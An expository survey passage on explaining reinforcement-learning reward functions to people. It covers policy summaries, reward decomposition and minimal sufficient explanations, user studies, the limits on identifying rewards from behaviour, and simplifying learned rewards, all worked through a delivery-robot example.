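Someone can correctly identify an agent's priorities and still be wrong about its reward weights. One Pac-Man agent earned 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost, but it spent most of its effort on normal pills because the maze contained so many. Septon and colleagues therefore counted "normal pills first, ghosts last" as the correct order of priorities, the reverse of the order of the rewards.

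States with large gaps also give little information about the size of a weight. The delivery robot's start is important because route C, past people, is so much worse than the pavement, but seeing the robot avoid route C doesn't show whether the penalty for people is 6 or 3. HIGHLIGHTS leaves out the states SCOT would pick, where the best actions are nearly tied, unless another action there is much worse.

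The choice of clips also depends on the agent's own Q-values, so Amir and Amir warn that a poorly trained agent may not recognise the states that people would consider important. Suppose the delivery robot has learned a penalty of 3 for each cell next to a person instead of 6. Route C then totals 20 − 6 − 6 = 8. The robot still takes the pavement, but the importance of the start falls from 8 to 2, no higher than that of the cell before the door, and the clip that involves people may drop out of the summary. If the robot had learned no penalty for people, route C would total 14, the importance of the start would be 6, and the clip would show the robot going straight past them.

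## Splitting expected reward into components

A policy summary shows what an agent does but leaves the viewer to work out why. Reward decomposition gives the reasons in the reward's own terms, by splitting the total that the agent expects from an action into its parts. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), write the reward as a sum of named components:

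R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a).

Each component c has its own Q-value, which counts only rewards of that kind. All the component Q-values assume the same future behaviour, so they add up to the ordinary Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

The agent still picks the action with the highest total. A designer can draw the components as bars, one set for each action.

### Reasons for preferring one action to another

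A reward difference explanation compares two actions by subtracting their components:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

A positive difference is a reason for a₁, and a negative one is a reason against it. The table compares the robot's first step onto the pavement (route B) with its two other possible first moves.

| Component | B against A (lawn) | B against C (people) |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0 | 0 |
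| Steps | −4 | −4 |
| Lawn | +6 | 0 |
| People | 0 | +12 |
| Total | +2 | +8 |

Delivery drops out, and so would a shaping reward for progress towards the door, because both are the same for every route.

With ten or twenty components, even the differences are a lot to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which has two parts. They first add up the sizes of all the negative differences to get the total disadvantage, d. The positive part, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of positive reasons that outweighs it:

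Σ Δ_c over MSX⁺ > d.

For B against A, d is 4. The lawn's +6 exceeds this, so the lawn alone is a sufficient reason to take the pavement.

The negative part, MSX⁻, shows why the positive part can't be smaller. Let v be the sum of all the reasons in MSX⁺ except the smallest. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of negative reasons whose combined size exceeds v. For B against A, removing the lawn leaves v = 0, so the 4 points lost on steps are enough to exceed it.

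Suppose that elsewhere the robot must choose between a pavement route of 14 steps and a short cut of 6 steps that crosses three lawn cells and passes one person. The pavement loses 8 points on steps but gains 6 on lawn and 6 on people. Neither gain alone outweighs the 8-point loss, so MSX⁺ must include both. Removing either one leaves v = 6, which is less than the 8 points lost on steps, and this proves that both reasons are necessary.

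Erwig, Fern and colleagues had proposed difference explanations and the positive part a year earlier, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (2018). In their test, an agent collected fruit on a grid where lightning could kill it. The reward had nine components, one for each fruit and one for lightning. In one state, moving right had disadvantages of 0.20 compared with moving up, but three fruits together worth 0.22 outweighed them. In the vast majority of comparisons, a single component was enough to outweigh the disadvantages.

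These explanations are short partly because they compare only two actions. Khan, Poupart and Black defined minimal sufficient explanations in 2009, but theirs had to prove that an action was better than every alternative. For the delivery robot's pavement route, such an explanation needs both lawn and people, because the pavement beats the other two routes for different reasons. A pairwise explanation needs only one of them, but the resident has to choose which alternative to ask about.

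### Where the components come from

Decomposition needs a reward that someone has already split into meaningful parts. Many hand-written rewards have this form. Juozapaitis and colleagues cite OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2, which had more than ten types of reward, including kills, deaths and net worth. In Erwig and colleagues' system, the programmer labels each reward with its type. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which presents a rival method, counts this requirement as a drawback, because the designer has to build both the agent and the reward function with decomposition in mind.

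One could in principle add the bars later by running a finished agent many times and recording how much of each component of the reward it collects after each action, but this would still require splitting the reward into components. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to produce the split. The model receives the reward function's code and a short description of the system, and it returns new code that computes each component separately, along with a list of component names. A programmer can check whether the components add up to the original reward by running both versions on the same states, but it is harder to check whether the names are accurate.

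The same reward can also be split in many ways. The delivery robot's designer could replace "steps" and "lawn" with "walking on grass", at −3 per step, and "walking elsewhere", at −1 per step. The robot would behave as before, but the pavement's advantage over the lawn route would be split into +9 for grass and −7 for walking elsewhere, instead of +6 for lawn and −4 for steps. A resident might conclude from the second split that the pavement's extra length matters more to the total than it did in the first. Septon and colleagues suggest asking users for the components, so that the split matches how they already think about the task.

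### When the component values are wrong

The delivery robot has only three routes, so its designer can calculate the components exactly. In larger environments an agent has to learn them. After each action, it moves its estimate for each component towards

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′),

where r_c is the reward just received for that component, s′ is the next state, and a′ is an action there. The choice of a′ determines what future the estimate describes. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three methods that make this choice differently:

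- Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) uses the action with the highest total across all components.
- The hybrid reward architecture (HRA), which van Seijen and colleagues introduced in 2017 to speed up learning, uses the best action for each component separately.
- Decomposed SARSA uses the action that the agent takes next in training, including the random moves it makes to explore.

Suppose the delivery robot has to take one step to reach its usual starting cell, and its random moves take it past a person on one in ten pavement trips. If we ignore any extra steps, the methods would give the rest of the journey the following values.

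| Method | Delivery | Steps | Lawn | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drQ | 20 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| HRA | 20 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Decomposed SARSA | 20 | −10 | 0 | −0.6 | 9.4 |

The robot cannot earn HRA's total of 14, because the value for steps is based on taking one of the short routes, while the values for lawn and people are based on avoiding both. With SARSA, the bars would make it look as if people stand beside the pavement, although the robot meets them only when it explores.

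Juozapaitis and colleagues found the same kind of error in a grid game with treasure, gold, cliffs and a monster. The HRA agent reached the cell directly below the treasure and then walked into a wall until the game ended. The total Q-values showed only that walking into the wall had a higher value than taking the treasure. The components showed that the extra value came from gold. The gold component was calculated as if the agent could still go back for the gold, so it was higher for any move that kept the game going, and taking the treasure would have ended the game. The other two methods learned the best policy here, and their component values were close to the true ones.

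Juozapaitis and colleagues also proved that drQ's components converge to the correct values if the agent stores them in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. The proof doesn't cover neural networks. In Lunar Lander, a neural-network version of HRA learned large positive values for components that could only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. They traced this to the optimiser, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. They doubt anyone would have noticed the error from the total values alone.

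Even when the bars are wrong, they can help engineers locate faults, but someone who doesn't suspect a fault will form the wrong idea of the agent's future. Correct bars can mislead too. In Lunar Lander, drQ's choices seemed to depend almost entirely on shaping rewards, such as those for speed and distance from the pad, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. Juozapaitis and colleagues took this as a warning that shaping rewards had come to dominate the agent's choices. But the difference for crashing is also small whenever both actions are about equally safe, however large the penalty is.

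### What people learn from the bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people who had not studied computer science or taken a course in AI. The researchers built a strategy game in which the agent's tank repeatedly chose one of four objects to attack. The agent's reward had six components, for damaging or destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. Each of the four possible actions had one bar per component, making 24 bars.

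One group saw the bars, another saw saliency maps, another saw both, and a control group saw neither. The researchers made the maps by changing one property of an object at a time, such as its health or whether it was friendly. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice before they saw the choice and its explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded the descriptions partly on whether they mentioned that the agent maximised its score.

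Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). The bars may still have had an effect by themselves, because when the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars scored significantly higher than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The corresponding result for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Part of the bars' advantage may have come from the tutorial, which described them as the AI's prediction of its future score. This description was close to one of the points the researchers were looking for, and 36 of the 46 people who mentioned maximising the score had seen the bars.

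The agent had learned with decomposed SARSA, and its bars had an error that this method can cause. During training it had sometimes attacked friendly units at random, so its bars showed heavy predicted losses from friendly damage even when it attacked an enemy. Yet the trained agent never seemed to attack friends if it had another option. All eight people who noticed this "paranoia" had seen the bars, which is encouraging for debugging, but most people who saw the bars did not mention it.

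The bars did not reliably help people predict the agent's next action. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and each of the four groups did best at some of them. The bars seemed most useful when an enemy tank threatened a friendly city. Many people expected the agent to defend the city, but it ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack. At one such decision, 19 people predicted correctly, and about two thirds of them had seen the bars. At another decision, with several similar forts, everyone who had seen only the bars was wrong. At three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best.

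Anderson and colleagues also reported the participants' workload in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer account of the same experiment. Participants who saw bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007). The group with both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. But that group also saw four rows of saliency maps, while the saliency group saw one, so the experiment can't separate the effort of combining two kinds of explanation from the effort of reading more maps.

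In the longer account, many people predicted the agent's next action by imagining which bars would appear. Those who saw only bars referred to the current state of the game less often than the other groups. Imagining the bars is sensible, but it may distract people from details on the map that affect the agent's choice.

### Bars and summaries together

Because bars explain one decision at a time, a designer has to choose which decisions to show. Septon and colleagues tested bars together with HIGHLIGHTS summaries. Some participants saw states selected by HIGHLIGHTS, and others saw states sampled at random from the agent's runs, so common states appeared most often. Within each group, some watched short videos, and others saw still images of the same moments with bars. The analysis included 127 people for the driving task and 159 for Pac-Man.

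In the driving task, both groups with bars identified the agents' priorities more accurately than both groups with videos, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018. In Pac-Man, all four comparisons had p-values below 0.001. Once people had bars, the method of choosing states made no significant difference overall. Septon and colleagues suggest that it may still have helped when an agent's two main priorities were close, and give these results for two agents:

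| What participants saw | Driving agent: speed above lane changes | Pac-Man agent: ghosts above normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled states, video | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS, video | 26% | 30% |
| Sampled states, bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS, bars | 55% | 31% |

This suggestion is tentative because the confidence intervals are wide and these are only two of the seven agents. For the Pac-Man agent, the bars added almost nothing once HIGHLIGHTS had chosen the states.

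The overall advantage of the bars is more convincing, but the task favoured them because they displayed the values of the components that participants had to compare. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that decomposition may have suited the task too well. In Pac-Man, they also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars also showed. The results don't show whether the bars would have helped people predict an agent's actions, a task on which Anderson and colleagues found mixed results.

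Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA. They argue that the bars are faithful to the agent because the agent uses these values to choose its actions. The bars do explain why an HRA agent picks an action, but Juozapaitis and colleagues' results show that HRA's values can be a poor forecast of the reward the agent will collect.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) combined bars with a display of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. People identified agents' preferences significantly better with the combination than with either part alone. With commonly visited states, people given only one part sometimes did no better than guessing. Adding information helped, as it did with the descriptions in the strategy game.

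### Separating the weight from the amount

Each bar mixes a weight with an amount. For a linear reward, a difference explanation has the form

Δ_c = w_c × (μ_c(a₁) − μ_c(a₂)),

where w_c is the weight of feature c, and μ_c is the amount of that feature that the agent expects to accumulate after each action. A designer who shows the weights and amounts separately gives the resident the information needed to tell a strong dislike of grass from a long walk across it.

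*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) separates the bars differently, by showing when the agent expects each reward. The lawn route's −6 would appear as −2 in each of three steps. On a simple route like this, a reader could then work out the weight.

Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024), in *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, use expected feature totals to answer people who propose a different route. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent can't see the whole state and acts on its beliefs about it. In their simulation, a robot with a limited battery searches a grid for a missing person. They use a version of Abbeel and Ng's formula that starts from a belief b:

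V(b) = α · μ(π),

where α holds the weights and μ(π) the expected feature totals. The user draws another path, and the system calculates its totals over every place where the missing person might be.

In one case, the robot finds the person in the top right corner. The user asks why it didn't go straight there by way of a nearby cell of interest.

| Feature | Weight | Robot's policy | User's path | Difference in value |
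|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell of interest | 3 | 0.036 | 0.684 | −1.9 |
| Missing person | 500 | 0.731 | 0.296 | +217.5 |

The user's path would have earned a higher discounted reward on this occasion, 334 against the robot's 270. But the user already knows where the person was. Before the search, the robot's policy had a much higher expected value, because it was better at finding the person across all the possible locations.

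Kraske and colleagues restate this as the robot's policy finding the person about twice as often. This is slightly too simple, because the totals are discounted, so finding the person late counts for less than finding them early. The totals therefore depend on both how often and how quickly the robot succeeds. An explanation for the public should probably use undiscounted frequencies.

Feature totals can also include things that earn no reward. In another case, the user asks why the robot did not visit a valuable cell, and the reason is that its battery would not last. Because the battery feature has a weight of zero, its reward bar would always be empty, but its feature total shows how often each plan reaches the battery limit.

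The method assumes that the user's path stays fixed whatever the robot observes on the way. Most people would change their plan if they learned something new, so the comparison may underrate the plan they had in mind. Kraske and colleagues presented two worked cases but did not test the explanations with people.

### Why decomposition belongs to both families

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* classifies decomposition as policy-based. A good argument for this is that the bars depend on what the agent will do. If a resident orders the delivery robot across the lawn, the robot's reward function stays the same, but the expected reward changes from −10 for steps to −6 for steps and −6 for lawn. Sanneman and Shah also planned to show the components for particular actions in important states, much as a policy summary would.

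A change to the reward can also leave some bars the same. If the penalty for each cell next to a person fell from 6 to 3, the robot would still take the pavement, and the bar for people would still be zero. The bars for an agent's chosen action therefore show least about what it successfully avoids. To see the penalty for people, the resident has to look at the bars for route C as well. Septon and colleagues' Pac-Man display showed only the chosen action, so it left out this comparison.

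Decomposition can be called feature-based because its bars are labelled with the features in the reward. Someone who only watches the robot avoid a lawn has to guess whether the reward penalises grass, soft ground or something else, whereas a bar labelled "lawn" identifies the feature. The feature's weight is harder to work out in Pac-Man than on the robot's map, because the viewer doesn't know how many pills the agent is predicted to eat.

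Decomposition is best treated as a hybrid of feature-based and policy-based explanation. The labels and signs give information about features, while the sizes of the bars depend on both the weights and the policy. The classification also affects how to interpret the experiments. Under the 2021 scheme, the bars and videos that Septon and colleagues compared are both policy-based, yet the bars worked much better for identifying priorities. The bars' success is therefore weak evidence that people can learn a reward by watching behaviour.

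## What each kind of explanation leaves undetermined

Even a perfect reasoner with unlimited examples of an agent's behaviour couldn't always recover its reward function, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. A list of features and weights specifies the reward function completely, but it doesn't determine what the agent does, which also depends on its environment and how it plans.

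### Different rewards, same behaviour

Behaviour can't reveal the scale of a reward, because doubling every weight leaves the robot's choices unchanged. It also can't reveal potential-based shaping, in which the designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and replaces the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that this never changes which policy is best. To see why, add up the extra terms over a trajectory of n steps:

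Σ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the task never ends and γ is below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect where the agent starts, so every policy's expected total changes by the same amount.

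The delivery robot's shaping reward for progress towards the door uses minus the distance to the door as its potential, so the robot loses a point for each cell it moves back. Suppose the designer instead gave +3 for each cell closer and took nothing away for moving back. Stepping back and forth on the pavement would then earn 3 − 2 = 1 point each time, so the robot could keep earning points without delivering anything. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in shaped rewards to bonuses like this, which don't come from a potential. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than scaling and potential-based shaping can make a worse policy look best.

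The same problem affects agents that choose with some randomness. Suppose the robot picks each route with a probability proportional to e^(total/2), so it takes the pavement on 72% of trips, the lawn on 27% and the route past people on 1%. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the logarithms of an agent's choice probabilities are a reward that would produce those choices. Here, doubling the logarithms to offset the division by 2 gives a reward of −0.65 for setting off along the pavement, −2.65 for the lawn, −8.65 for the route past people, and 0 for everything afterwards. The gaps between the routes are 2 and 8 points, as under the true reward, but this version has no penalty for grass or people and only restates what the robot does. A viewer could not tell from the robot's trips that this is the wrong reward.

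*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity comes from the problem itself, not from any particular method of inference. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite sets of states and actions.

### Which evidence separates which rewards

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions many kinds of evidence cannot distinguish, even with unlimited data. The table gives five of its results. In every row, rewards for steps that can never happen also remain unknown.

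| What the viewer sees | Changes to the reward that the viewer can't detect |
|---|---|
| Every best action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| How often a noisy agent takes each action | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
| The exact total of each complete trajectory | Shaping with zero potential at the start |
| How often a noisy judge prefers one complete trajectory to another | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
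| How often a noisy judge prefers one part of a trajectory to another, down to single steps | None |

Most policy-based explanations provide evidence of the first kind or less, because a few routes don't show the best action everywhere. Suppose the delivery robot's penalty for each cell next to a person were 2.5 instead of 6.

| Penalty per cell next to a person | Route A (lawn) | Route B (pavement) | Route C (people) | Best route | Best route with the pavement closed |
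|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 2 | B | A |
| 2.5 | 8 | 10 | 9 | B | C |

The pavement is best under both rewards, so even a viewer who knows all four features and the other three weights can't tell from the best route which reward is being used. Knowing the features does exclude some alternatives, such as the shaped reward, because progress towards the door isn't one of the four.

A robot that makes mistakes would reveal the difference. If it chose randomly in the way described above, it would pass people on 1% of trips with the higher penalty and 31% with the lower one. Noise helps because the robot makes a mistake less often when that mistake loses more points. But the viewer must know how the noise works, and Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy judges rely heavily on the exact form of the noise. Someone who assumed that the robot always took its best route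 would draw the wrong conclusion from the same trips.

Printing the totals next to the routes or ranking all three routes would also distinguish the two rewards. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when scaling, shaping and moving reward between outcomes can turn one into the other. The two people penalties can't be turned into each other this way, although they lead to the same best policy.

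Combining explanations can help if they leave different things undetermined. Q-values can't show how a reward is divided between the possible outcomes of an action, but they change when a designer adds shaping. The total rewards of complete trajectories reveal that division but may stay the same when shaping is added. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves fewer possible rewards than either source does alone. A display could therefore show both Q-values and the total rewards of complete trajectories.

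Developers usually train language reward models on choices between responses to the same prompt, and the predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 points to the score of every response to one prompt would leave the predictions unchanged. Because of this ambiguity, a response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another.

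### When the environment changes

As long as the pavement stays open, a resident can predict the robot's route without knowing whether the people penalty is 2.5 or 6. If roadworks close the pavement, a robot with a penalty of 2.5 takes route C past people, which totals 9, over route A across the lawn, which totals 8. With a penalty of 6, it crosses the lawn, because C's total falls to 2. A resident who had watched a hundred trips along the pavement would have no basis for predicting which route the robot would take.

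A second environment can also provide the missing evidence. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite Cao and colleagues (2021), who showed that behaviour from several environments narrows the set of possible rewards. SCOT, the algorithm for choosing teaching demonstrations, benefits from this when it picks several maps.

Whether a task ends also affects what behaviour can reveal about the reward function. Suppose a security robot patrols forever and loses a point at every step. Every patrol incurs the same step penalty, so raising the penalty from 1 to 3 would not change which patrol the robot chooses. For the delivery robot, the same increase would make the three routes total −4, −10 and −10, so the robot would cross the lawn.

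The ambiguity is much worse if actions have random outcomes and the reward depends on the outcome. Suppose the robot has to walk along an icy kerb, where each step leaves it on the pavement 90% of the time and slides it onto the lawn 10% of the time. The true reward is −1 for the first outcome and −3 for the second, an average of −1.2. A learned reward of −4 for staying on the pavement and +24 for sliding onto the lawn has the same average:

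0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 24 = −1.2.

The two rewards give the same Q-values, so no behaviour on this kerb could distinguish them. If the ice gets worse and the robot slides half the time, the true average becomes −2 but the learned average becomes +10, so the robot would seek out the kerb. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the probabilities change. One equation fixes the reward's average under the old probabilities and another sets its average under the new ones. When the probabilities differ, some reward always satisfies both equations, so the learned reward could have any average in the new conditions.

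This result holds only if the reward can vary separately with each outcome. If it depends only on the current state and action, reward can't be shifted between outcomes, and this ambiguity disappears. A linear reward with one lawn weight also rules out most such cases, because the robot's trips across other lawns would contradict a +24. A neural reward model has no such restriction unless its developers build one in. Listing the two rewards would immediately show the error.

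### What the weights leave out

Someone who reads the weights can see whether the people penalty is 2.5 or 6, but to predict what the robot will do, they also have to know the map and work out the best route themselves. In the SCOT example, the best route was different on each of the three maps, although the weights were the same.

Even a reader with the correct map can predict the wrong route, because the weights don't include the discount factor. The totals so far have used γ = 1. With γ = 0.9, the robot values a delivery on the tenth step much less than one on the sixth. Route B then totals

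20 × 0.9⁹ − (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹) = 7.7 − 6.5 = 1.2.

If the second, third and fourth steps of route A are on the lawn, the route totals 11.8 − 4.7 − 4.9 = 2.2. The robot crosses the lawn even though its weights have not changed.

The weights also don't show how well the agent pursues its reward. A robot that looks only two steps ahead, or that had too little training, may take a bad route even if the weights are correct. This is one reason to study the reward and the policy separately. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* notes that when a trained agent fails, its behaviour alone often can't show whether the reward or the training was at fault. Reading the reward can show whether it was at fault, but finding errors from training still requires checking the policy.

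Michaud, Gleave and Russell nevertheless expect rewards to be easier to understand than policies in many environments, and expect the gap to grow as agents become more capable. They borrow an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a local friend drives a visitor to the airport through unfamiliar streets. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but can predict that they will reach the airport. This is a good argument for explaining goals to someone who cares about the outcome, but knowing the goal is less useful to a pedestrian on one of those streets, who needs to know where the car will turn.

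### Mistaken beliefs about the environment

A viewer can also misread behaviour because they are wrong about the circumstances. Suppose a resident sees the robot cross the lawn, not knowing that roadworks have closed the pavement. The resident assumes that the robot rejected the pavement route, and infers that each lawn cell carries a penalty of at most 1.33 times the step penalty, when the true figure is 2. If they try to correct the robot by raising the lawn penalty above 4, it will walk past people instead. Reward-learning algorithms can make the same kind of mistake. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study which found that wrong assumptions about the options available to a person can have catastrophic effects on what an algorithm infers.

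In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested how people's beliefs about an environment affect their judgement of routes. They studied feedback that people give to an agent, not explanations that people receive. Their 211 participants helped plan routes for an elf who had to reach a cookie on a grid without falling into holes. Participants saw either grassy or icy ground, then were randomly assigned to read either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and the elf could slide off an edge. Everyone had the same goal. Nobody saw the elf carry out a plan, so participants couldn't find out whether the message they read was true.

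Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that made the elf replan. The researchers measured whether the resulting routes were closer to the best routes for slippery ground or for stable ground.

The direct and indirect effects of the messages that Shaheen and colleagues report add up to about one standard deviation on this measure for each kind of ground. They attribute 0.59 standard deviations on grass and 0.33 on ice to changes in how likely participants thought a slip was. The rest of the effect did not pass through that rating. Some participants may simply have followed the message's implied advice, although the researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground without recommending a route. A single rating may also have missed part of what people believed. The experiment randomised the messages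 but not the beliefs, so the evidence that the messages changed feedback is stronger than the evidence that they did so by changing beliefs. The effects did not differ reliably between the three kinds of feedback.

People probably use the same beliefs when they interpret a route. In the reward used to compute the best routes, falling into a hole lost 100 points and each step lost 1. Suppose the elf passes one cell beside a hole to save four steps, and a viewer wrongly believes it has a one-in-three chance of slipping in. If we ignore discounting, the viewer would conclude that a fall loses at most 12 points, since a third of 12 equals the 4 points saved. On stable ground, where the elf can't slip, the same route is compatible with any penalty.

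A false belief about the ground affects someone who has read the weights differently. They know that a hole loses 100 points, but wrongly predict that the elf will take the longer way round. Once they learn that the ground is stable, they can correct their prediction without changing their idea of the reward, whereas the viewer who inferred a loss of 12 would have to reinterpret every route they had seen.

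The agent can also have false beliefs. If the delivery robot's map wrongly shows the pavement as closed, the robot will cross the lawn even though its weights are correct. Shaheen and colleagues cite 2011 research which found that people can interpret an inefficient action as sensible planning based on a false belief. A resident who suspects a map error needs to see the robot's map as well as its reward, because neither the route nor the weights would reveal the error.

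### Choosing an equivalent reward that is easier to read

The fact that many rewards lead to the same behaviour also gives designers some freedom. If two rewards are equivalent, they can show people the simpler one. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search for it automatically:

r′ = argmin J(r̂), over all rewards r̂ equivalent to r.

Jenner and Gleave treat rewards as equivalent if they differ only by potential-based shaping, which preserves the ranking of policies in any environment. A program adjusts the potentials by gradient descent to reduce a cost that should be low when a reward is easy to read. It needs only the original reward's outputs, so that reward can be any kind of neural network.

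Two costs have been tried. The sparsity cost is the average of f(r) over many steps, and favours rewards that are mostly zero. The smoothness cost is the average of f(rₜ − rₜ₊₁), and favours rewards that change little from one step to the next. In both, f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|).

The original reward on a 10 × 10 grid was 1 for a goal square and 0 elsewhere. It was then obscured with three different potentials, one of them random. Minimizing either cost function recovered a reward close to the original. The method also worked on a second reward, which encouraged the agent to follow a diagonal path.

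Rewards learned from simulated preferences or demonstrations were harder to simplify. On the grid, those learned from preferences still looked very noisy afterwards, though the goal was often easier to see. Those learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true reward, and shaping couldn't remove the difference. In mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the simplified rewards were clearly easier to follow, but some noise remained. Jenner and Gleave argue that this noise probably reflects real errors in the learned reward, because the method removed almost all the shaping they added to the true reward. They judged readability from their own plots, so the results don't show whether other people would understand the simplified rewards better.

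The cost also determines what counts as simple. For a move between two neighbouring pavement cells, one closer to the delivery robot's door, the original reward is −1 in either direction. Shaping for progress towards the door changes this to 0 for moving closer and −2 for moving away. The logarithmic sparsity cost for the pair is lower for the shaped version (log 1 + log 3 = 1.10) than for the original (2 log 2 = 1.39), but "every step loses 1 point" is easier to remember. The smoothness cost is lower for the original, which stays constant along the pavement. Jenner and Gleave recommend using several costs and letting people choose between the results.

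A looser definition of equivalence would allow simpler rewards, but they would be valid in fewer situations. If the designer needed to preserve only the best route on the original map, the display could show a loss of 1 point for each lawn cell or cell next to a person. The lawn route would total −3, the pavement 0 and the route past people −2, so the pavement would still be best. If the pavement closed, a reader would expect the robot to walk past people, but it would cross the lawn.

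The simplified reward also differs from the one the agent learned from. Shaping preserves the best policy but can make it easier or harder to find, so Jenner and Gleave warn that training on the two rewards may produce different behaviour. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial Q-values include the potentials. Shaping can therefore give the learner a head start, and removing it from a display hides this. A robot trained only on a reward for reaching the door might wander for a long time before finding it, and a reader of the simplified reward would have no reason to expect that.

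Readers can use the simplified version to request changes, provided the designer applies them as additions to the original reward. If a resident asks for one more point of penalty on each lawn cell, the designer can subtract that point from the original reward, and the two versions will remain equivalent. Copying a number from the simplified version into the original is not safe. For example, moving closer to the door along the pavement earns 0 in the simplified version. If the designer copied that 0 into the original but left moves away at −1, the pavement route would total 18 instead of 10, and the robot would have much less reason to take a short cut.

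## Experiments that compare the two families

People forget numbers, misread routes and plan badly, so only experiments can show which kind of explanation helps them more. Few experiments have compared the two families directly, and those few gave participants quite different tasks.

### The 2021 predictions

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* predicts that feature-based explanations will work better in simple domains and policy-based explanations in complex ones. Sanneman and Shah distinguish four kinds of complexity and expect three of them to affect which family works better.

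| Kind of complexity | What it measures | Expected effect as it rises |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Number of features | Advantage shifts from features to behaviour |
| Feature | How hard each feature is to interpret | Advantage shifts from features to behaviour |
| Environment | Size and type of the state and action spaces | Advantage shifts from features to behaviour |
| Situation | Other tasks the person must do at the same time | Both families do worse, but the better one stays the same |

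The first three don't always rise together. If the delivery robot served a whole town, its reward would still have four familiar features, but its environment would have thousands of cells. A resident could memorise the weights and do well on the feature tests, yet fail to find the best route across town. If the features were obscure but the map was small, the resident could make no sense of the feature list but could still copy the robot's route. Which family of explanations works better may therefore depend on the kind of complexity and the kind of test.

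Sanneman and Shah planned to test their six techniques in four domains: a simple grid world, Lunar Lander, a domain with threats and waypoints, and that same domain with a second task, in which the person also had to monitor a robot crossing rocky ground. The last two differ only in the extra task, so comparing them would isolate its effect. The grid world and Lunar Lander differ in features, controls and environment size, so a difference in results between them would be hard to attribute to any one of these.

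### What Sanneman and Shah found

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* compared a broad range of explanation techniques on rewards with different numbers of features. When rewards had more features, people understood them less well and reported more workload. Showing people the reward directly was effective regardless of the number of features. Abstractions supported understanding better than any other technique except showing the reward directly. For complex rewards, abstractions were also associated with lower workload and better ratings, while full or nearly full reward information was associated with higher workload.

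Lee describes the study's two domains as a grid world and a waypoints task, and notes that direct weights did better in them than HIGHLIGHTS, which picks clips by gaps in Q-values. So the predicted reversal did not appear as the number of features grew, at least over the range Sanneman and Shah tested. The two most effective techniques were both feature-based.

The result is weaker evidence about demonstrations of behaviour in general. HIGHLIGHTS can leave out the close choices that reveal how two weights compare, so demonstrations chosen to teach the reward would have been a stronger comparison. Two of the four tests that Sanneman and Shah proposed also match the format of direct information.

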